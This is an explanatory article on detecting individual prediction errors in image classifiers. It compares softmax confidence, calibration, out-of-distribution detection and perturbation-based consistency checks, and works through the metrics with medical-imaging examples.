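# Detecting a model's errors by checking its consistency, compared with calibration and out-of-distribution detection

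## What does it mean to detect a model's errors?

In machine learning, error detection means deciding whether a single prediction is likely to be wrong, without access to the true answer. Researchers also call it failure prediction or misclassification detection. It differs from measuring accuracy on a labelled test set, which describes a model's average performance. A classifier with 93% accuracy will get about 7 of the next 100 cases wrong, but the accuracy figure doesn't identify which ones. Radiologists and inspection camera operators need to know which ones because they have to decide case by case.

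Most methods give each prediction a confidence score, a number taken from the model's ordinary output and used to rank predictions by trustworthiness. Consistency checks instead change the input slightly, or examine the activations inside the model, and treat unstable or conflicting results as evidence of error. The related subjects of calibration and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection use many of the same techniques for different purposes.

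### From an image to a prediction

Take a chest radiograph and a classifier with three possible answers: pneumonia, normal and lung lesion. The image enters the network as a grid of brightness values. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, the image's representation at that layer. The last layer produces one raw score per class. These raw scores are the logits, and they can have any size and either sign. The softmax function converts them into positive numbers that add up to one. For class k, with logit zₖ,

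pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the logits are 2 for pneumonia, 1 for normal and 0 for lesion. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, here pneumonia.

Three common confidence scores can be calculated from these numbers. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the probability of the predicted class. The logit margin is the gap between the highest and second-highest logits. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over the classes, so a low value means high confidence. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and ln 3 ≈ 1.10 when the probability is split equally among three classes. The table compares the scan above with a second one whose pneumonia logit is 4.

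| Score | Formula | Logits 2, 1, 0 | Logits 4, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | maxₖ pₖ | 0.665 | 0.936 |
| Logit margin | highest z − second-highest z | 1 | 3 |
| Entropy | −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ | 0.83 | 0.27 |

The margin determines the MSP exactly when there are two classes, but not when there are three or more. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 1 have the same margin as 2, 1 and 0, but the MSP drops to 0.576 because the third class takes a larger share of the probability. All three scores come from the same pass through the network that produced the prediction, so they add almost no computation.

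The softmax output has the form of a probability, but the formula doesn't guarantee that predictions with an output of 0.665 are right 66.5% of the time. The exponential also grows fast, so a modest change in one logit can change the output a lot, as in the second scan.

### Four questions about one scan

Detecting a model's errors means determining whether its prediction for a particular input is wrong, such as a classifier's prediction of pneumonia from a scan. The answer depends on both the scan and the classifier, because a different classifier might get the same scan right.

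A classifier is calibrated if its stated confidences match its accuracy, a comparison that only makes sense for groups of predictions. In the usual example, from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. A prediction for a single scan, made with confidence 0.665, is either right or wrong, and neither outcome shows that the classifier is miscalibrated.

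Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tries to determine whether an input, such as a scan, comes from a different distribution than the training data. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, distinguishes two broad types of distribution shift. In covariate shift, the inputs look different but the classes stay the same, as when a hospital buys a new scanner. In semantic shift, new classes appear, such as a disease that was not in the training set. Only semantic shift guarantees an error, because the classifier has no correct answer to give.

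A consistency check tests whether a model's prediction stays the same after a change that shouldn't affect the right answer. For example, blurring a radiograph very slightly doesn't change the patient's condition, so a classifier that predicted "pneumonia" before the blur should predict it again afterward. If the prediction changes to "normal", that is a reason to suspect an error. If it stays at "pneumonia", the classifier is consistent, but it could still be wrong about the patient's condition.

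Detecting unfamiliar inputs can be very different from detecting errors. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on images from one American hospital and tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. The networks still ranked patients fairly well at the new sites, but the decision thresholds tuned at the first hospital transferred badly. One network caught 42% of the cases of edema (fluid in the lungs) at the original hospital but under 1% at Stanford. In Hanoi, 43% of that network's positive findings were correct. A perfect out-of-distribution detector would have flagged every Hanoi scan, since none came from the original hospital, but a doctor would still not know which findings were correct.

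### Measuring calibration, ranking and risk

The table lists six invented predictions, from most to least confident, for working through the standard measures. In each row, the last two columns are calculated as if the user accepted that prediction and every one above it, and rejected the rest.

| Confidence | Correct? | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | yes | 1/6 | 0 |
| 0.91 | yes | 2/6 | 0 |
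| 0.88 | no | 3/6 | 1/3 |
| 0.85 | yes | 4/6 | 1/4 |
| 0.62 | yes | 5/6 | 1/5 |
| 0.55 | no | 6/6 | 1/3 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. With n predictions in total and Bₘ the set in bin m,

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |accuracy(Bₘ) − average confidence(Bₘ)|

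We sort the six predictions by confidence into four bins of width 0.25. The lower two are empty. The bin from 0.5 to 0.75 holds two predictions with average confidence 0.585 and accuracy 0.5, a gap of 0.085. The top bin holds four with average confidence 0.905 and accuracy 0.75, a gap of 0.155. The average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin, is about 0.13, where zero would be perfect. Six predictions are far too few for a serious estimate.

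AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The four correct and two wrong predictions make eight pairs. All four correct predictions score above the error at 0.55, but only two of them, at 0.98 and 0.91, score above the error at 0.88. The correct prediction therefore scores higher in 6 of the 8 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Halving every confidence would make the ECE much worse but leave the AUROC unchanged. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth et al., 2022) accordingly treats calibration and ranking as independent requirements.

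The risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among accepted predictions (risk) against the share of predictions accepted (coverage), as a user accepts predictions from the top of the ranking down. Accepting the top two predictions in the table gives a coverage of one third and a risk of zero, while accepting all six gives a risk of one third. The area under this curve (AURC) summarizes it in one number, and lower is better. In the simplest version, it is the average of the risk column, here 0.186. A perfect ranking of the same six predictions would put both errors last and score 0.089, not zero, because the two errors still count when all the predictions are accepted.

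AURC is designed to depend on the classifier's accuracy, so it penalises any extra errors the classifier makes. This matters because some confidence methods change how the classifier is trained. Jaeger and colleagues point out that such a method can raise its AUROC by making the classifier worse, provided the extra errors are easy to spot.

### The 2016 baseline

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) made MSP the field's standard baseline. It defined error detection and OOD detection as two separate problems, proposed AUROC as a common measure, and tested MSP, the simplest available score, on both. For error detection, Hendrycks and Gimpel split each test set into correct and incorrect predictions and measured how well MSP separated the two groups. The results below cover handwritten digits (MNIST), small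 photographs in 10 and 100 classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), film reviews sorted into positive and negative (IMDB), and grammatical tagging of newspaper text.

| Task | Error rate | Mean MSP when wrong | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.7% | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| IMDB | 11.9% | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Newspaper tagging | 3.7% | 0.71 | 0.96 |

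The third and fourth columns are consistent because MSP can rank answers well even when its values are too high. Wrong answers on MNIST had an average probability of 0.86, but correct answers usually scored higher still. Similarly, when Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to the digit classifier, the average MSP was 0.91, yet MSP separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90. On OOD detection more generally, MSP was useful but uneven. Its AUROC was 0.95 for separating CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes, but only 0.61 for separating newspaper text from weblog text.

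A high AUROC should be read alongside the error rate, because when errors are rare, low scores on even a small fraction of correct predictions can produce as many false alarms as true ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also reported precision, the share of flagged predictions that are errors. On MNIST, the AUROC was 0.97, but precision averaged over the possible thresholds was about 0.48, meaning roughly half of the alarms would be false. This is still a large improvement over flagging predictions at random, which would give a precision of 0.017.

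Ten years later, maximum softmax probability (MSP) is still used as a baseline. Jaeger and colleagues compared it with a range of newer methods over many kinds of shift and found it the best overall. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, still call it "the standard failure predictor" while proposing a replacement. Using entropy instead rarely makes much difference. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, trained a standard image network on CIFAR-10 and measured an AUROC of 0.9230 for MSP and 0.9233 for entropy. Any check that needs extra computation therefore has to be compared with MSP, which performs fairly well without it.

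### Handing doubtful cases to a person

A score becomes useful once someone uses it to make a decision. Usually this is done through the reject option, where the system issues a prediction if the score passes a threshold and otherwise abstains and refers the case to a person. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to work by Chow and by Hellman in 1970.

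Chow's rule gives the best threshold when the costs are known. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and a referral costs c, where c is between 0 and 1. If a prediction is correct with probability p, issuing it costs 1 − p on average, so the system should issue it when 1 − p ≤ c, that is, when p ≥ 1 − c. If a radiologist's time costs a tenth as much as an error, the threshold is 0.9. Using MSP as an estimate of p, the system answers automatically for the scan at 0.936 and refers the scan at 0.665 to the radiologist. However, the true p is unknown, as *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) notes.

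Using MSP in this way relies on calibration. With only a good ranking, one can instead collect some labelled cases and pick whichever threshold gives an acceptable error rate or number of referrals. Gogulapati did this with 1,000 labelled images and a statistical bound meant to keep the error rate among accepted predictions below 5%. A threshold on entropy accepted 85% of the test images, and the model was wrong on 2.05% of those, compared with 7.08% of the whole test set. The guarantee assumes that future images come from the same population as the labelled ones, which is not the case at a new hospital.

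Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons for rejecting a case. Ambiguity rejection applies when the model cannot determine the right answer, for example because two diseases look alike on the image. Novelty rejection applies when the input is too unlike the training data. This distinction roughly matches the one between error detection and OOD detection, and it affects the design. A filter that compares scans with the training set before the classifier runs can catch novelty, but it cannot reject a scan because the classifier gave pneumonia and normal nearly equal scores.

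In medical use, withholding uncertain predictions reduces errors but does not eliminate them. Alshamlan (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, withheld predictions with confidence below 0.6 or entropy above 1.0. Out of 1,000 images, the rule withheld 18, of which 12 were errors, and the error rate among the rest fell from 3.40% to 2.24%. The rule withheld only six correct predictions, but it missed 22 errors, and the result comes from a single pair of thresholds whose selection is poorly documented. In the Hanoi radiographs, Chapagai and colleagues kept only the half of one network's positive findings that were furthest above the decision threshold. This reduced the share of false findings from 57% to 42%, which is still too high for safe clinical use.

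A much larger example comes from breast-cancer screening in Germany. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) studied software built for "decision referral", in which the AI marks clearly normal and clearly suspicious examinations and leaves the uncertain ones to radiologists. The software tagged 57% of about 462,000 examinations as normal. Radiologists still read those examinations, but faster, and found 20 cancers among the roughly 155,000 normal-tagged examinations in the AI-supported group. Full automation would have missed those 20 cancers, because a reject rule refers only the cases that its score marks as doubtful.

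### Two kinds of consistency check

A confidence score is computed from the output for one unaltered input, and Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, observe that such scores cannot show whether a prediction would survive a small, harmless change. One kind of consistency check tests this by making several slightly blurred, rotated or brightened copies of the image, running the classifier on each, and comparing the answers. The simplest summary is label stability, the share of copies on which the classifier keeps its original prediction. If it still predicts pneumonia for five of six altered copies of a radiograph, label stability is 0.83. The reasoning, given in *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations* (2018), is that changes that occur in ordinary photography and leave the content of the image alone should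 affect a correct prediction less than a wrong one. The other kind of check leaves the image as it is and looks for disagreement inside the network. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018), for example, compares the representation at each layer with those of training images to see whether the intermediate layers support the class that the final layer picks. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, use a related test of whether the classifier agrees with a second, simpler classifier that labels an input by its nearest training examples.

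## Why are calibration and out-of-distribution detection not enough to find errors?

A method can be perfect at calibration or at out-of-distribution (OOD) detection and still fail to separate a classifier's right answers from its wrong ones. Calibration concerns the average accuracy of a group of predictions, such as all those made with a confidence of 0.6, and OOD detection concerns whether an input, such as an image, comes from the same distribution as the training data.

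### Calibrated scores that rank badly

A classifier that gets 80% of its cases right and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. But its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers, so its AUROC for detecting errors is 0.5, the same as guessing. If the cases are scans, a radiologist with time to recheck one in five can't use the confidence scores to choose which ones.

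A second classifier, also right 80% of the time, gives a confidence of 0.60 whenever it is right and 0.55 whenever it is wrong. Its AUROC is 1, and a threshold of 0.58 catches every error without a single false alarm. Its calibration is terrible, because predictions at 0.60 are always right and predictions at 0.55 never are. If the two values fall into separate bins, the ECE is 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.43. (One wide bin holding both would give only 0.21, since it compares an accuracy of 0.80 with an average confidence of 0.59.)

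Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) make the same point in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* with a simulation of 10,000 predictions. One model's confidence p is the true probability that its answer is right, and p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The other model gives the same answers but reports its confidence as 0.9 + 0.1p, which is always between 0.9 and 1. The ECE is 0.02 for the first model and 0.45 for the second, but the AUROC is 0.82 for both.

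Zhu and colleagues explain the difference using proper scoring rules, which are penalties that a forecaster minimises on average by stating the true probabilities. The average penalty has three parts. Calibration loss is the gap between the stated confidence and the accuracy at that confidence. Grouping loss arises when a model gives the same confidence to answers with different chances of being right. Irreducible loss remains even when the forecaster states the true probabilities, because some outcomes are still uncertain.

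Suppose the classifier with a constant confidence of 0.8 is always right on half of its inputs and right 60% of the time on the other half. Its confidence has a mean squared error of 0.16, of which 0 is calibration loss, 0.04 is grouping loss and 0.12 is irreducible. Giving the two halves scores of 1.0 and 0.6 would remove the grouping loss and raise the AUROC from 0.5 to 0.81. The ECE would not change, because it is 0 for both versions.

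### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommended in 2017, is a simple and popular way to calibrate a network after training. It divides every logit by the same positive number T before the softmax:

confidence = maxₖ exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The user chooses the T that makes the probabilities fit best on labelled images held back from training. A T above 1 lowers the confidence, and a T below 1 raises it. The largest logit stays the largest, so the predictions and the accuracy don't change.

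With two classes, the formula reduces to 1 / (1 + exp(−m / T)), where m is the logit margin. A larger margin gives a higher confidence whatever the value of T, so the ranking and the AUROC stay exactly the same. With three or more classes, T also affects how much the lower-scoring classes count, and this can reorder inputs. Compare two scans:

| | Logits | MSP at T = 1 | MSP at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
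| Scan A | 10, 8, 0 | 0.881 | 0.727 |
| Scan B | 10, 7, 7 | 0.909 | 0.691 |

Scan A has one close rival class, and scan B has two more distant ones. Raising the temperature increases each rival's probability relative to the top class. B has more rivals, so its confidence drops below A's. Bernhardt and colleagues write that temperature scaling has no effect on failure detection, which is exactly true for two classes and roughly true for more.

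The reordering is usually small. Zhu and colleagues measured it for three networks on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Fitting the temperatures on held-out images lowered the AUROC by 0.002 to 0.018. Even fitting them on the test set, which nobody could do in practice, raised it by less than 0.003.

Temperature scaling can also prevent a rounding error. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the softmax can round many high confidences to exactly 1, after which they can no longer be ranked. Jaeger and colleagues found that at the standard 32-bit precision, this lowered the AUROC of MSP from 0.949 to 0.859 for a vision transformer (a newer type of image network) on CIFAR-10. They recommend using 64-bit logits or applying a temperature before the softmax. Comparing a new method with an MSP that has this error can make the new method look unfairly strong.

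### Methods that improve calibration but hide errors

Other methods change the training or replace MSP with a different score. Zhu and colleagues tested whether methods that work well for calibration or OOD detection also help find errors. They trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, repeated each experiment three times, and measured how well the networks' confidence separated right from wrong answers on ordinary test images. The table gives the AUROC for one network, ResNet110.

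| Method | What it does | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, standard training | baseline | 0.901 | 0.849 |
| *For calibration* | | | |
| Mixup | trains on blends of two images and their labels | 0.862 | 0.846 |
| Label smoothing | trains towards targets slightly below 1 | 0.814 | 0.824 |
| Focal loss | gives easy examples less weight | 0.907 | 0.846 |
| Lₚ norm | penalises large logits | 0.882 | 0.821 |
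| *For OOD detection* | | | |
| LogitNorm | fixes the overall size of the logits in training | 0.888 | 0.796 |
| Outlier exposure | trains for low confidence on outlier images | 0.900 | 0.838 |
| ODIN | alters the input slightly and rescales the logits | 0.795 | 0.690 |
| Energy | scores the combined size of the logits | 0.847 | 0.768 |
| ReAct | clips unusually high activations | 0.799 | 0.749 |
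| Maximum logit | uses the highest logit without softmax | 0.850 | 0.777 |

Only focal loss on CIFAR-10 beat the baseline, and only slightly. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper from the same group, reports a standard deviation of 0.006 between runs for the baseline's AUROC on CIFAR-10, so the small differences in the table could be noise. The drop of 0.087 for label smoothing is far too large to be noise. Label smoothing also nearly tripled the AURC, from 0.0095 to 0.0259, although accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. Networks trained on the much larger ImageNet dataset showed the same pattern.

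The calibration methods improved calibration. Focal loss cut ResNet110's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 15.0% to 5.7%, but the AUROC fell slightly. Zhu and colleagues explain that these methods reduce overconfidence by lowering confidence on the whole training set, including easy images, which erases some of the information about which images are hard. Average confidence then matches average accuracy better, but the confidence scores of right and wrong answers overlap more.

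*Two Sides of Miscalibration* (Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan, 2023) argues that calibration can help if done properly. A network can be overconfident about some classes and underconfident about others, which a single temperature can't correct. The paper's method gives each class its own temperature, based on the signed average gap between confidence and accuracy in that class. The idea is plausible because errors cluster in certain classes. Gogulapati's CIFAR-10 network, for example, labelled 67 dogs as cats and 66 cats as dogs. Lowering the scores of a class in which a network is overconfident could move that class's errors down the ranking.

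Ao and colleagues tested this on a network for Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They removed the predictions with the highest entropy step by step, as if referring those images to experts, and plotted the accuracy of the rest. Ordinary temperature scaling gave higher accuracy than no calibration, and class-wise scaling gave higher accuracy still, especially when 15% to 40% of the images were referred. Label smoothing started with the highest accuracy but fell behind once 5% of the images had been removed.

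The two groups therefore agree about label smoothing and disagree about rescaling a finished network. The evidence for class-wise scaling is more limited, because the comparison with other calibration methods covers only one network on one dataset. Similar curves for several ImageNet networks also rose more steeply after class-wise scaling, but Ao and colleagues give no AUROC for any of them. Still, the curves suggest that a method can improve calibration and ranking together if it adds information about where a network goes wrong, so the harm isn't inherent in calibration.

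### Unfamiliar but right, familiar but wrong

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector may flag an unfamiliar image that the classifier recognises correctly, and rejecting that image discards a good prediction. The classifier may also mislabel an image that looks just like its training data, and even a perfect OOD detector would not flag that error.

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brighten CIFAR-10 test images to illustrate how out-of-distribution detection can reject correct predictions and accept wrong ones. Their network classified 93.7% of the original images correctly, 80.4% at twice the brightness, 55.2% at three times and 37.9% at four times. There is no exact brightness at which the images become out-of-distribution. A detector that flagged every image at twice the brightness would discard about four correct predictions for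 every error it caught, while one that accepted all the original images would miss the 6.3% that the network got wrong.

They then simulated a perfect OOD detector, using their knowledge of which images were OOD, to see how many errors it would catch. They paired each of three image collections with nine kinds of OOD data: three sets of new classes, three covariate shifts (brightness, blur and pixelation) and three attacks designed to fool the network. They ran each combination on two networks, for 54 tests in total.

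Even in the easiest case, images from new classes, the perfect out-of-distribution detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most tests. All the missed errors were on in-distribution images, and every prediction it rejected was wrong. Under covariate shifts and attacks, it missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many correct predictions.

The share of errors that a perfect OOD detector misses depends heavily on the mix of inputs. If a classifier with a 5% error rate on known classes receives 10,000 images from those classes and 10,000 from new ones, the detector misses 500 of the 10,500 errors. If only 500 images come from new classes, it misses half of the errors. The second mix is closer to normal use, where most inputs belong to known classes.

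Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors and found that their ranking changed when the task switched from finding OOD inputs to finding errors. One of them, Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the representations of the training images and flags anything that falls outside. It caught the largest share of errors but not the largest share of OOD inputs. Leaving out the training images that the network misclassified (127 of 50,000 for one network) raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while precision stayed at about 68%. Those images belonged to the training distribution, but including them had made the boxes cover regions where the network makes errors.

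### Why the two tasks need different scores

Errors are most likely where classes overlap, whereas OOD inputs can be anywhere that training data are rare. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with two classes on a line. Suppose the classes are equally common, with centres at −2 and +2 and a standard deviation of 1. At 0, both classes are equally likely, so the classifier can only guess. At 4, the input almost certainly belongs to the right-hand class. But training data are half as dense at 4 as at 0, so a detector that looks for rare inputs would flag an input at 4 before one at 0, even though an error is much less likely at 4.

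For error detection, the best rule is Chow's, which rejects an input when its highest class probability is too low. For OOD detection, the best rule rejects an input when

p(x | in) / p(x | out) ≤ (1 − π) / π

where p(x | in) and p(x | out) are the densities of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and π is the share of familiar inputs. The class probabilities don't appear in this rule at all. MSP does reasonably well at both tasks because some unfamiliar inputs also fall between the classes, where confidence is low. It misses those that lie far out on one side.

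A similar conflict affects scores that use the size of the logits. A scan with logits of 9, 8.9 and 0 has a higher maximum logit than one with 4, 1 and 0, so it ranks as more trustworthy by that score. But the first scan's MSP is 0.52, compared with 0.94 for the second, because its top two classes are almost tied. Large logits may well show that an image resembles the training data, but they don't show which of two similar diseases it contains.

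*Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) directly compares such scores on one ImageNet network, with photographs of textures as the OOD images. The table gives the AUROC for each task. In the combined task, half the test images are OOD, and the score must separate correct predictions from both ordinary errors and OOD images.

| Score | Ordinary errors | OOD images | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
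| MSP | 0.862 | 0.872 | 0.870 |
| Energy | 0.758 | 0.905 | 0.877 |
| Maximum logit | 0.773 | 0.906 | 0.881 |

Energy and the maximum logit perform slightly better on the combined task only because so many of its images are OOD. If few images were OOD, their weakness at detecting ordinary errors would matter much more.

### The cat-dog classifier and the airplane

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that detectors built on ordinary classifiers are badly suited even to OOD detection. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs learns whatever features separate cats from dogs. An airplane may have some of those features, so the classifier may call it a dog with high confidence. Confidence measures how sure the classifier is when choosing between cat and dog, and feature distance measures how far the image's representation lies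 from those of the training images, but neither measures whether the image shows either animal.

In one experiment, a network was trained on airplanes, cats and trucks and then given dogs. Its representations of dogs largely overlapped with those of cats, since its training had never required it to tell them apart. Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure of how far a representation is from the nearest class centre, separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The problem was also common in larger networks. Across 14 models trained on ImageNet, confidence thresholds that accepted 95% of the familiar images also accepted over 60% of the out-of-distribution images on average.

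The opposite mistake occurs with ambiguous images. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects but carry only one label, and networks often classify them with low confidence. Confidence scores separated these photographs from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Low confidence on such a photograph is a false alarm for OOD detection but a sensible warning for error detection, because the network could easily pick the wrong object.

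To estimate how much better a detector could get, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the representations of both familiar and OOD images, although a real detector would not have the OOD images for training. Even for the largest model they tested, the classifier's AUROC was more than 0.05 short of perfect on a difficult set of new classes. They call this shortfall irreducible, which seems too strong, since a non-linear detector, or one that used earlier layers, might find information that a linear classifier on the last representation can't. Either way, existing detectors did much worse than this classifier.

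### Softmax confidence is hard to beat

If neither calibration nor OOD detection is a reliable substitute for error detection, new scores have to be compared on errors directly. Jaeger and colleagues did this with FD-Shifts, a benchmark that tests scores from separate research fields on six image collections. The tests cover ordinary test images, corrupted images, unfamiliar subclasses of known classes and entirely new classes. The table compares the AURC of MSP and Mahalanobis distance for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100. Lower values are better.

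| Test images | MSP | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.014 | 0.021 |
| Corrupted | 0.069 | 0.083 |
| New subclasses | 0.070 | 0.158 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 0.238 | 0.219 |
| New classes from Tiny ImageNet | 0.255 | 0.222 |
| House numbers | 0.456 | 0.470 |

No method from the literature consistently beat softmax confidence over the whole benchmark, whether that confidence came from a single pass or was averaged over 50 passes with random parts of the network switched off. Mahalanobis distance was better for two of the three sets of new classes and worse everywhere else. Out-of-distribution scores did best on new classes that were very different from the training data.

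Results on medical images are similar. Bernhardt and colleagues compared nine scores on six datasets, covering tissue slides, kidney cells, abdominal CT, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and retinal photographs. None consistently outperformed the softmax baseline, and they found the same when they repeated most of the comparison with two other network designs. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks, were more accurate but didn't consistently separate the remaining errors from correct predictions any better. TrustScore, the nearest-neighbour score of Jiang and colleagues, worked well on some datasets but poorly on the kidney-cell and pneumonia datasets, where the representations of different classes were less clearly separated.

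Even a baseline that is hard to beat can miss many errors. Its AUROC was above 0.75 on every medical dataset, but with a threshold that wrongly flagged 20% of the correct predictions, it still missed a very large share of the errors on most of them. Kalita and Singh cite another medical benchmark, under distribution shift, in which no single score was consistently best. Adding more signals doesn't always help. When Gogulapati combined feature distance with confidence and entropy, error detection got worse, though this was a single run.

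Some training methods improve on MSP. Zhu and colleagues propose training networks towards flat minima, which are settings of the weights where small changes make little difference to the training loss. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* reports that this raised the AUROC for errors on CIFAR-100 from 0.841 to 0.872 and accuracy from 72.0% to 75.2%. That paper's own method, which treats unusual training images differently from typical ones, raised the AUROC on ImageNet from 0.862 to 0.871. Both methods require retraining the network, so they don't help a hospital that has bought one already trained.

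### What calibration and OOD detection do well

Calibration matters when someone has to set a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9 from Chow's rule, the classifier with confidences of 0.60 and 0.55 would refer every scan to a radiologist, despite its perfect ranking. Calibrated confidences also let the hospital estimate the number of errors before anyone has checked the scans. If 200 accepted scans have an average confidence of 0.97, about six of the predictions should be wrong.

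Underconfidence is a problem as well as overconfidence, because it sends too many correct predictions to experts. Ao and colleagues found it in many recent image networks, including ConvMixer, which was underconfident in 90% of the ImageNet classes. Class-wise temperature scaling reduced ConvMixer's expected calibration error from 17.4% to 0.8%. Such corrections require labelled images similar to those the network will be used on, and calibration usually gets worse under distribution shift.

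Out-of-distribution detection is most useful when none of the available answers is right. A cat-dog classifier can't label an airplane correctly, however well calibrated its confidence is, so the only safe response is to reject the image. One option is to add a class for "anything else", but Li and colleagues found that this works only if the training examples for that class resemble the unfamiliar images the classifier is given later. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It rejected bottles and cans but had trouble rejecting hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

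A score called SIRC combines softmax confidence with a second signal from the network's features, which helps detect OOD inputs without losing much of the information in the softmax. In the ImageNet and textures test in *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection*, the AUROC for OOD images rose from 0.872 with MSP to 0.885 with SIRC, while the AUROC for ordinary errors barely changed, from 0.862 to 0.861.

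## How do checks that change the input work?

Comparing a model's answers on slightly altered copies of an input requires no retraining or access to the network's internals, so it suits a hospital that has bought a finished classifier.

### The procedure

The check has four steps:

1. Choose changes that should leave the right answer alone. For a radiograph, these might be a slight blur and a small rotation. For a question to a language model, the usual change is a paraphrase.
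2. Run the model on the original and on each altered copy. Six changes mean seven runs instead of one.
3. Measure how much the outputs disagree, and turn the result into a score.
4. Set a threshold and refer the predictions on the wrong side of it to a person, as with any confidence score. Without labelled cases, the user can still refer the least stable 5% of predictions, but won't know how many errors remain among the rest.

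### Why an error might be less stable

A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one per class. A small change can alter the prediction only if the image lies close to a border between regions, which is also where errors are most common. The logits roughly indicate how close an image is to a border. For the scan with logits of 2, 1 and 0, lowering the pneumonia logit by 0.5 and raising the normal logit by 0.5 makes the two equal, so any further shift changes the prediction to "normal". For the scan with logits of 4, 1 and 0, both shifts would have to be three times as large.

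Under the right conditions, stability can approximate the probability of being right. In the previous section's example, two classes lie on a line, with centres at −2 and +2 and a standard deviation of 1. An input at x belongs to the right-hand class with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−4x)). If a classifier has its border at 0 and the check adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation s to a positive x many times, the share of copies that keep the label is Φ(x / s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table compares this share with the true probability for three noise strengths.

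| Input x | Chance that the label is right | Stability, s = 0.1 | Stability, s = 0.42 | Stability, s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.75 |

Weak noise changes almost no predictions, and strong noise makes even safe predictions look doubtful. In *Consistency Calibration*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment with a neural network and two overlapping clouds of points, for which they could calculate the true probabilities. At the best noise strength, stability over 100 copies differed from the true probability by about 0.3% on average. Estimating the probability from the accuracy of points with similar confidence, as the ECE does, gave an average difference of 0.38% at best.

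All this assumes that the classifier's border is roughly in the right place, because stability depends on the distance to that border. If the border were at −1 instead of 0, the classifier would assign an input at −0.5 to the right-hand class. That answer would have only a 12% chance of being right, but with s = 0.42 its stability would be 0.88.

Real networks show some of the expected pattern. Tao and colleagues found that, among CIFAR-10 predictions with confidence above 99%, the gap between the top two logits was much smaller when the prediction was wrong. A disturbance therefore flips wrong predictions more easily than correct ones, although the softmax gives both a probability near 1. This gap, the logit margin, contains the same information and can be measured without making altered copies of the input. Kalita and Singh conclude that on ordinary images stability adds little to the margin.

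### Choosing the changes

Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2020), in *Classification Confidence Estimation with Test-Time Data-Augmentation*, treat a photograph as one of many that someone could have taken of the same object, from other angles or in other light. They use altered copies of the photograph in place of the others. The classifier's accuracy on these copies would be a good measure of confidence, but the true label is unknown, so they measure agreement with the original prediction instead.

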